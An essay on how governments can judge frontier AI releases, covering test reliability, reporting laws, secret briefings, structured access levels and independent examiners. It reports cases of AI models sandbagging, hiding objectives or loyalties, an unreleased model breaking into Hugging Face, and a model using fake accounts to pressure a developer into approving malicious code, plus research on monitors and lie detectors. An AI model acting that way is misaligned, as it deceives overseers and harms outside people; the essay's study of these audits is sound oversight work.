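> Larch can sometimes help an attacker break into the computer systems that run water supplies. Its safeguards stopped most but not all attempts in our tests. Three of the four examiners would accept the risk once water companies have installed a software fix. The fourth thinks the tests were too short to tell. Tests of this kind miss some dangerous models. We will publish a fuller account by 1 September.

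The government could vote to delay release until June, or until the developer blocks the method, without knowing the name of the software. It can also see what the briefing leaves out and whom to ask about it. The public version gives far less detail, but it should leave a reader about as worried as the examiner.

An attacker still learns from the public version that some water-control software has an unfixed flaw, which narrows the search. A cautious writer might hold that version back until water companies have installed the fix, but that would leave citizens out of a vote in May.

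### What the report is worth to a voter

A simple calculation gives an idea of which parts of the government's version matter most. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. Releasing a safe model is worth +10, releasing a dangerous one is worth −100, and holding a model back is worth 0. A holder who releases every model blind can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 per model, so refusing them all would be better.

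Now suppose the holder gets a test report and releases only the models that come back clear. The catch rate, c, is the share of dangerous models that the test correctly flags. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of safe models that it flags by mistake. The value of this policy is

V = 0.9 × (1 − f) × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − c) × 100

With a catch rate of 80 per cent and false alarms of 10 per cent, the safe models that pass add 8.1 and the dangerous ones that pass subtract 2, so the policy is worth 6.1. If the catch rate is 30 per cent, the dangerous models that pass subtract 7 and the policy is worth only 1.1. At 19 per cent, the policy is worth zero. At or below that rate, the report gives the holder no reason to release a model, because the holder would do at least as well by refusing every model.

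A clear report looks the same at all of these catch rates. A holder who thinks the test catches 80 per cent when it catches only 10 per cent expects to gain 6.1 per model but loses 0.9. If the test does catch 80 per cent, a holder who distrusts it and refuses every model gives up the gain of 6.1 per model.

Holders need to know how reliable the report is more than they need the hazardous detail. A perfect test would be worth 9, so at a catch rate of 80 per cent, reading the transcripts could add at most 2.9, and only if the holder's own experts used them to correct every mistake. Sharing the transcripts also creates a risk of leaks. In the earlier illustration, 32 governments had a 28 per cent chance of at least one leak a year. Even if a leak did only a tenth of the harm of releasing a dangerous model, the expected harm in the first year would be about 2.8, nearly as much as the transcripts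 could add.

Experts may need to read the transcripts to find out whether a test is reliable, but a few trusted experts can do this and tell the holders how good the test is. Examiners can also measure the catch rate by running the test on models already known to be dangerous, as the examiners of Larch did.

The briefing should state the number of such trials. Eight catches in ten trials give an estimated catch rate of 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 44 to 97 per cent. The policy is useful across that whole range. With three catches in ten, the interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, and the holder can't tell whether the report is useful at all. The briefing should also state how many times the developer ran the test. If the developer may try again after a bad result and show only the clear one, a dangerous model has two chances to pass. If the two runs are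 independent, an 80 per cent catch rate falls to 64 per cent.

The other numbers in the example are guesses, and holders will disagree about them. If one model in five is dangerous, the catch rate has to exceed 64 per cent before a clear report justifies release. If one in ten is dangerous but the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the catch rate has to exceed about 92 per cent. If a briefing gives the error rates, each government can apply its own numbers instead of accepting the ones assumed in a verdict that the model is "safe enough to release".

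### The summaries that already exist

Several laws and institutions already produce summaries of AI risk, though none of them wrote these for foreign governments voting on a release.

| Summary | Writer | Who receives it | What the writer may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model report under the EU Code of Practice | Developer | The European Commission's AI Office; the public may get a shortened version | From the public version, anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets |
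| Transparency report under California's SB 53 | Developer | The public | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| Disclosures under New York's RAISE Act | Developer | The public; a state office also gets incident reports | Much the same as in California |
| System card | Developer | Anyone | Whatever the developer chooses, within these laws |
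| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts | Governments and the public | Little needs removing, because the authors work mainly from published research |
| Briefs of the UN scientific panel | Independent experts | UN members and the public | Little, for the same reason |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, comes closest to a briefing for a decision-maker. A developer that has signed it sends the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report has to explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. These conditions are especially useful because the Office can learn from them which facts could change the decision. The Office's copy is meant to be unredacted.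 Under the Code, that copy does not go to the 27 member governments, and governments outside the EU get only what the developer publishes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the best rule on redaction. A developer must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then see how much is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the reason was honest. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

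Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement covers models like the unreleased OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face, which a report required only at release would leave out. The public has no right to see the summaries. New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

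A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to report test results and describe the model's safeguards. Cards can run to hundreds of pages and often contain more evidence than any law requires. California lets developers use them to meet its reporting requirement. But the developer that writes the card also wants to sell the model. Cards rarely give a catch rate, so readers can't tell how many dangerous models would have passed the same tests.

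The two expert reports help governments set thresholds or judge how common dangerous models are, but neither addresses whether a particular model should go on sale next month. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on more than 100 experts and a panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations. Its writers have no model to sell, and it describes where researchers disagree. The other report comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and a mandate to inform policy without prescribing it.

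The panel's second thematic brief, published the day before the Bridgetown summit, gives general advice of this kind. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel told countries that they could use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, depending on the problem and their resources. The panel was also uncertain how frontier models would affect productivity across whole economies. This uncertainty is relevant to the +10 in the calculation above, which developers have an interest in overstating.

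### What Congress learned in secret

The US Congress has made decisions from secret summaries for decades. American law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of both houses informed. To prevent leaks about the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit briefings to eight people: the party leaders in each house and the senior member from each party on each committee.

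In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on war with Iraq, the intelligence agencies produced a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons and a shorter public version. The secret text recorded that the State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme, and that Energy Department experts doubted that some aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium. The public text replaced the bureau's dissent with a reference to "most analysts" and dropped many phrases that marked a claim as a judgement, though none of these caveats would have helped anyone build a weapon. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing them had misrepresented the agencies' views to the public.

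Members of Congress could read the full 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons in a secure room, but The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past its five-page summary. A dissent that appears only on page 80 of an AI report would likewise be of little use to readers who stop at the summary.

A reader can also get the facts and still be unable to judge them. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret programme to intercept communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult his staff, and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. The programme continued, and after the press revealed it in 2005, the administration pointed out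 that it had briefed congressional leaders. Rockefeller had participated only nominally, but his participation gave the programme a kind of approval that he had refused to give.

False assurance is harder for the people being briefed to detect. The CIA told Congress that its harsh interrogations of terrorism suspects had produced intelligence that stopped attacks. The Senate Intelligence Committee later checked 20 of the agency's most prominent examples against its internal records, and reported in 2014 that each was wrong in fundamental respects. The CIA admitted some errors but disputed that conclusion, as did most of the committee's Republicans. Either way, members had relied for years on the agency's own account of the programme they were judging, and most of the committee heard nothing about the programme until 2006.

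AI developers are in a similar position when they summarise their own tests. The evaluation group METR, for example, thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples the company had left out of a public risk report. Courts have the same difficulty when they summarise secret evidence for a defendant. The congressional cases suggest that a briefing on AI should put dissent and uncertainty on the first page, that someone other than the developer should check it against the full record, and that holders should be able to bring their own expert.

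### The cryptography findings of 2026

In the Larch example, the writer could explain the danger without naming the software. In late 2026, the US government and several AI companies had to brief the world on a discovery whose name alone may reveal most of the secret, because a skilled mathematician who heard it would know where to look.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. They had reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did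 not name the affected methods, and they withheld their techniques and the exact timelines of discovery, perhaps because the timelines would help a rival estimate how much work repeating the discoveries would take.

Some cryptographic findings are less hazardous. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described in detail the HAWK attack and another on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so criminals gained nothing from reading about them.

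Most organisations that read the December statement had to decide how soon to replace their old encryption. The statement could safely advise them to move to the post-quantum standards instead of naming the weak method, because that advice is right whichever of the older methods is weak. The two companies also disclosed that they had brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. This was better evidence of urgency than a description would have been, because the companies knew the secret and were spending money on it, and it didn't reveal the method.

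The official messages were much less clear about urgency. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The same day, the NSA and two other offices said in a joint statement that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move.

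These messages can all be true. A threat may be serious without being immediate, and there is reason to upgrade networks that carry military secrets first. But the agencies didn't give a probability or a range of dates, or say how sure they were. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged in price. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

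In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) criticizes NIST, the US agency that sets civilian encryption standards, for what it left out of its 3 December statement. NIST named no affected methods and did not seem to address the secret findings. It said it had assessed research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in the post-quantum standards. That research appears to be a different result, a theoretical attack on those standards that Anthropic had published on 30 November and that outside cryptographers judged impractical. A hurried reader could easily have taken NIST's confidence to cover the secret findings too.

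Readers also could not find out whether anyone disagreed. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access if they talked. Partial accounts circulated instead, some possibly from people with inside knowledge. Soghoian feared that panic would push organisations into a rushed upgrade that could itself take down important systems.

NSA guidance also gave outsiders a clue to what had been redacted. It listed particular encryption methods for operators to remove, and at least one respected engineer publicly inferred from the list which kind of method the hidden discovery affected, though the inference may have been wrong. Before a briefing is published, a skilled outsider should try to reconstruct what it hides, using every related document that is already public.

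Britain's account was clearer. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's published research. He would not name the affected methods, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. This was an example of tiered briefing, in which an ally receives more detail than the public. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, so its government and the two American companies were working to very different dates, although all three had access to restricted information.

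Other governments also had a stake in whether the AI work should continue, which was a larger decision than when to upgrade. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had been telling the NSA and the government's AI testing centre about their progress since the summer, and that the administration asked them to pause the work. It is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. Other states that rely on the same encryption had no part in these decisions, and for months could not have known there was a decision to make.

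If such states had been given a vote on the pause, they would have needed to know how likely the work was to produce a usable attack, how soon, how long the upgrade would take, and whether a rival was close to the same result. They would not have needed the mathematics. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This gives voters part of what they need without revealing a method, and is more useful to them than most of the official wording. It still carries some risk, because a rival could learn from it that the computing power might be worth using.

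Secrecy may not protect the findings for long. Two companies reached them separately, and they acknowledge in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This favours a briefing that includes a date for fuller disclosure, based on how quickly users can replace the weak methods.

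The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes rules the NSA was considering, including security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work. Governments rarely give clearances to foreigners. If the findings of this work were open only to Americans, every other state would have to accept an American summary or find an American it trusted.

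## Letting outsiders test a model without handing it over

Governments that don't want to rely on a developer's own tests need outsiders to test the model. Structured access would let those outsiders use it without getting a copy of the weights.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers let people use a model without letting them copy it. The model stays on the developer's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. The developer can decide who may use the model and for what, watch for breaches, and later withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

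Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI approved users before giving them access, banned some uses, such as spam, and judged others case by case. Microsoft researchers had worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't run the chatbot or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot.

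One objection to structured access is that it leaves developers in charge. Shevlane replies that people who download a model gain the freedom to use it but no power over how others use it. Sharing that power would require governments or other bodies to set the rules for access.

Most outside testing still works much as access to GPT-3 did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators have typically tested a version of the model through an interface before its release. In 2026 some also began to work inside developers' offices. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging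 Face. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more such assessments.

### What a tester can see and change

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it passes the text so far through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and the model uses the last layer's activations to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks a token and repeats the process.

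With black-box access, testers write requests and read the replies. To find out whether a model will help with a forbidden task, they ask in many different ways and count how often it complies. Rare failures are easy to miss. If the model would comply once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it comply at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.999^n. That is about 10 per cent for 100 attempts, and testers would need about 3,000 attempts to reach 95 per cent. A model that receives a million such requests after release would comply about 1,000 times.

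Grey-box access adds some internal data, often the probability of each token. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so testers can calculate how likely a particular harmful reply is even if it never appeared. They still can't list every way of wording a harmful reply, but they can estimate the chance of getting one more precisely and with fewer attempts.

White-box access lets testers read and change everything inside the model. They can calculate gradients, which show how the output would change if each number inside the model changed slightly. Instead of guessing, they can use these gradients to search for a request that defeats a safeguard. They can also look in the activations for signs that a reply is false. Finally, they can fine-tune the model, training it further on a few examples, to find out whether it has an ability that it normally refuses to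 use.

Researchers define "white-box" and "grey-box" access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while other researchers include simple fine-tuning under grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to the logs and instructions of a system in use, but not to the model's internals. A briefing should list what the testers could do, because "grey-box" alone may mislead readers.

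### Running an internal test from outside

Testers can run some white-box tests without holding the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the developer gives testers a mock model and mock data that they can inspect freely. The testers write their test as a program and debug it on the mock model and data. They then submit the program to the developer, which runs it on the real model on its own servers and sends back the results.

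A simple lie detector shows how little has to leave the building. It computes a score

s = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weightings of the same length, and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b using replies that they already know to be true or false, so that false ones tend to score higher. The list h may contain thousands of numbers for each token, but the testers need only s.

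Testers who can choose w freely can still extract individual activations, one at a time, by setting every weighting except one to zero in each request. The developer therefore has to review requests or limit their number. But reviewing requests also lets the developer reject an awkward test by calling it a security risk. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling such disputes.

Fine-tuning can work in a similar way. The testers upload examples, the developer trains a separate copy of the model on them, and the testers question that copy through the interface. OpenAI offered customers this kind of fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in 2023. More flexible tools exist mostly as research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure testing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

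### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to make the word more precise in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026). They use separate scales for what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine the scales into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

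| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Replies and written reasoning; versions without refusals; filters on or off | Standing instructions; topics covered in training; how well safeguards perform; brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 working days | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Token probabilities; fine-tuning on the testers' own data; the filters' responses | How the developer ran its tests; settings and connections to other tools | At least 20 working days | A large jump in ability |
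| AL3 | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards goals the testers define; the filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

A company can give testers different amounts of each kind of access. For example, one that wants to protect its training methods could give testers deep access to the model but tell them little about how it was made. But more of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for less of another. A hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour may be very hard to find from the model's replies alone, even for testers who have the full training data. Extra documents also help little if testers don't have time to read them.

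In January the same researchers thought that companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. They knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

Their scale for time runs from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 working days. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, so even AL1 includes it. In practice, evaluators have often had much less. The British government's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had three weeks at Anthropic in 2026, but only one person took part, examining one part of a monitoring system.

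With less than about three weeks, testers mostly reuse old tests and have little time to design new ones or repeat those that fail. A longer period may delay a release that would have been safe. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so the version on sale differs from the one tested.

### What deeper access has found

In early 2024, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible requests, and replies alone don't show whether the model or a filter around it prevented the harm. A developer that knows the test questions can also fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as a minimum requirement, partly because its results reflect how a system actually behaves.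 The two positions are compatible, but neither establishes how much better testers do with deeper access.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors ran an auditing game, in which teams look for a flaw that the organisers already know about. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to an interface did not. Because the successful team also had the training data, the result doesn't show that it needed the weights.

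*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a harder game, in which testers looked for models that were sandbagging, or performing worse on a test than they could. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities. The testers spent 160 person-hours studying the models' replies and some of their internals, and judged only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and declared one of the sandbagging models the only one fit to release. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to fine-tune the models, they judged two of the five correctly.

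Fine-tuning was more useful than that score suggests. Later analysis showed that a single correct example of the task was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The testers would probably have caught the second model if they had had time to try this on every task. But fine-tuning also improved some of the harmless models, which made them look as if they had been sandbagging too.

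By the end of the game, the testers had caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged two of the three harmless ones. In the earlier calculation, with one dangerous model in ten, following a test with those error rates would be worth −2 per model, which is worse than refusing every model. Five models are far too few to estimate error rates, but the result is a reason not to assume that skilled testers with good access have a high catch rate.

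Black-box tests can also do better than expected. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit them. They then gave an AI investigator different tools and ten guesses per model. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. Its best result was 58.0 per cent, with a black-box tool that used a second model to write varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that examined the internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models but made almost no difference on another.

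The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It sometimes failed to use a tool or to separate useful evidence from noise, so a better investigator might learn more from the target's internals. Haiku's best tool also fed the target raw text, which a public chat service doesn't normally allow, so testers would still need a special interface, though not the weights.

Goyal and colleagues published the most systematic comparison in November 2026. They varied access, the amount of data and the size of the testers' own program across three tasks. More queries helped much more than internal access in measuring whether a small model treated two groups differently, since that difference lies in the outputs. But internal access was essential for detecting a developer that secretly substituted the model's answer to a different question. With only the outputs, the testers'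 program did no better than chance, however many queries it had.

Their third task was to detect lies by four large language models. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers, the average score was 0.90. With one layer, it was 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing.

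That is encouraging, because a developer could run the detector on one layer and return only the scores, without exposing the model. However, full-access detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged 0.67 on other kinds, and deeper access sometimes made them worse. The tests for unequal treatment and substituted answers used tiny models with five inputs each, so those results may not carry over to frontier AI.

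### What testers could leak

Access through an interface protects the weights better than it protects everything else. AL1 already includes versions of the model without refusals, so a tester, or a thief who steals the tester's password, may be able to get help with a weapon. The term "black-box" refers only to how far testers can see into a model, not to how dangerous its replies are.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through its replies. In distillation, the rival sends the model many requests and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, after consulting 39 experts.

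The RUSI framework rates the risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high. It rates the risk of model theft as medium when testers can see the model's replies and high when they can read its internals. Access to token probabilities falls between the two, since these can reveal details of the model's size and design. Letting testers change the internals is the most dangerous overall, because someone could remove safeguards or insert a hidden trigger. Testers who need to alter a model should work on a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards. Test results and training data carry a high risk of accidental exposure.

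Screening testers is not enough to prevent a leak if they receive the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

RUSI proposes safeguards of three kinds:

- **Technical:** developers would watermark outputs, require hardware security keys, make accounts expire automatically, and keep sensitive tests in environments from which nobody can export files. Secure enclaves, a form of protected hardware, could also shield the weights.
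- **Procedural:** developers and testers would screen staff, record and review sessions, look for suspicious patterns of requests, and limit each tester to what the test requires.
- **Contractual:** testers would agree not to collect replies for distillation, to destroy data afterwards, and to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours.

The ratings are expert judgements, and there are few public records of leaks to check them against. Hurel and colleagues considered only private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. A company can sue a testing firm that breaks a contract, but it would have much more trouble enforcing one against a foreign government, so the technical safeguards matter more when testers work for another state.

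Testers may add only modest risk compared with the risk that developers already accept from their own employees. Casper and colleagues point out that employees know more than auditors would, and that competitors regularly try to recruit them.

### Matching access to the decision

The best level of access depends on what the holders have to decide.

| Decision | Access the testers need | Reason |
|---|---|---|
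| Where to set a risk threshold | Black-box access to models already on sale | They can learn how well the tests measure ability without seeing a secret model |
| Whether to allow a training run | Black-box access to the previous model, and detailed information about the plan | The new model doesn't exist yet |
| Whether to release a minor update | AL1 | They can repeat earlier tests and compare the results |
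| Whether to release a much more capable model | AL2, or AL3 if they suspect hidden abilities | Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss |
| Which safeguards to require | AL2 | They need the filters' responses, and results with the filters on and off |
| Whether to end a pause | The same access as in the tests that led to it | Otherwise a better result may only mean a weaker test |
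| What to do after an incident | Logs, staff and the model involved, usually on site | The model's replies today don't show what it did then |

Many states could use black-box access at the same time to test the public version of a model in their own languages. Far fewer people should get access to the model's internals or to versions that don't refuse requests.

The gap between the access investigators need and the access they usually get is largest in incident reviews. An outside regulator who arrives after the event typically has only black-box access, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. The three researchers who investigated at OpenAI got further because they worked on site. Goyal and colleagues report that the three still had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public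 information from their report. A government deciding whether to penalise a developer would have good reason to ask for more access than that.

### Running the model in another country

Remote testers depend on the developer and its home government to keep the connection open, and the US directive of June 2026 showed that a government may close it. A state that wants more secure access could ask the developer to run the model at a licensed site on the state's own territory. The licence would specify who may enter the building, which tests they may run, and who controls the encryption keys and the off switch.

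Cloud companies already run commercial models in data centres in several countries, so weights do cross borders. The difference is who controls the machines. If the developer can switch off the licensed site from abroad, the host state is hardly more independent than with remote access. Otherwise, the host comes close to possessing the model.

A local site does have other advantages. The host could test the model on hospital records or copies of its power network without sending that data abroad. Its inspectors could check the machines directly, and its researchers could run long experiments without waiting for a foreign company to approve each one. But the site would need expensive chips and a new model every few months, and the developer might be slow to send its latest one.

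The greatest danger is that the host government, or a spy on its staff, copies the weights. Shevlane calls controlling software on a user's own hardware an uphill struggle, and a state that owns the building can do far more than an ordinary user. Each additional site also raises the chance of a leak, whereas a single site can give many countries remote access.

The testers could also travel to the model. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. AI testers from several states could likewise work in a secure room at the developer's site, with deep access to the model and no way to take a copy with them. For most of the decisions in the table, this would give them better evidence than remote access would, and it wouldn't create another copy abroad. The developer's government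 could still refuse them visas, so the agreement would have to include the right to send testers.

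## Using trusted intermediaries to examine what others may not see

A trusted intermediary is a body that examines a developer's restricted evidence and reports its conclusions to decision-makers who may not see that evidence. For example, governments might send testers to spend a month in a developer's secure room. The testers may not repeat some of what they learn there, but they can report a conclusion for the governments to vote on.

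Each step can fail. The developer may show only the tests that went well. The examiners may misread the evidence, or soften a finding because they hope to be invited back. Holders would struggle to notice these failures, because careful and careless examiners can both report that the risk is low. But holders can look at the terms the examiners work under, which don't need to be secret.

### The terms of appointment

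A developer that chooses and pays its own examiner gives the examiner a reason to please it. In 2000 Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding large debts from its investors.

Better evidence comes from Gujarat in India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment there with the state regulator. For some factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change helped.

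In an AI version, every frontier developer might pay a levy, and a body that answers to the holders might assign the examiners. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) doesn't settle on a way to pay examiners, but it calls for urgent exploration of alternatives to payment by the developer. It also recommends that examiners disclose financial ties, and that standard contracts be used to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor.

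Examiners need clearance too. If the developer's home government is responsible for granting it, that government can exclude an examiner by never deciding on the application. An agreement could set a deadline for these decisions and let the government reject a limited number of nominees, but not choose their replacements.

The power to replace an examiner can be as useful as the power to appoint one. José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, lost his post in April 2002 after the United States campaigned to remove him. A tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful, but by then the organisation had a new head. Fixed terms would help protect examiners, as would a rule barring the developer and its government from dismissing them without the holders' consent.

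The threat of lawsuits tends to discourage examiners from speaking up. A developer can sue an examiner who reveals too much, but a foreign government that relied on an examiner's mistaken assurance of safety usually has no contract with the examiner and may have no claim. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, while keeping careless auditors liable.

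Finally, the terms should specify who may publish a dissent. In the Larch example, one examiner's dissent reached both the voting government and the public. A security reviewer could remove hazardous details from a dissent but should not be able to remove its conclusion. If the developer can block a whole report, holders should know that, because they can't see how many reports were blocked.

### Who examines frontier AI now

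Most existing examiners depend on the consent of the company they examine.

| Intermediary | What it sees today | Whose permission it needs | Main doubt about its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Models before release, sometimes for a week or less | The developer's | Its government may want the developer's investment or services |
| Private evaluator, such as METR | Anything from one written report to most of what an employee sees | The developer's | It loses its access if the developer ends the arrangement |
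| Audit or consulting firm | What its contract covers | The developer's | It may have other business with the developer |
| Joint testing by several states | Some models before release; otherwise openly available ones | The developer's, unless the weights are public | The states may be allies that share methods and information |
| International consortium | Nothing, because it is only a proposal | Its members', unless a law gives it access | Developers would be members |

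Britain set up its institute in 2023 without legal power to demand a model, but the institute has still published findings that were awkward for a developer and for itself. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer, uninvolved in the test, into approving malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed in public about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. An examiner that only passed on the company's view would have given holders only one of these explanations.

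In February 2025, the British government signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That July, it signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that also covered investment in Britain. Nothing suggests that either agreement changed a test result, but a foreign government might reasonably ask whether one did.

METR, a nonprofit, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents they use internally. Few other outsiders have been able to compare the companies in this way.

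METR's access to Anthropic grew in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators moved into the company's offices with access comparable to an employee's, and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The evaluators work on company equipment, so Anthropic could in principle see which records they open. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that the arrangement raises questions about independent oversight.

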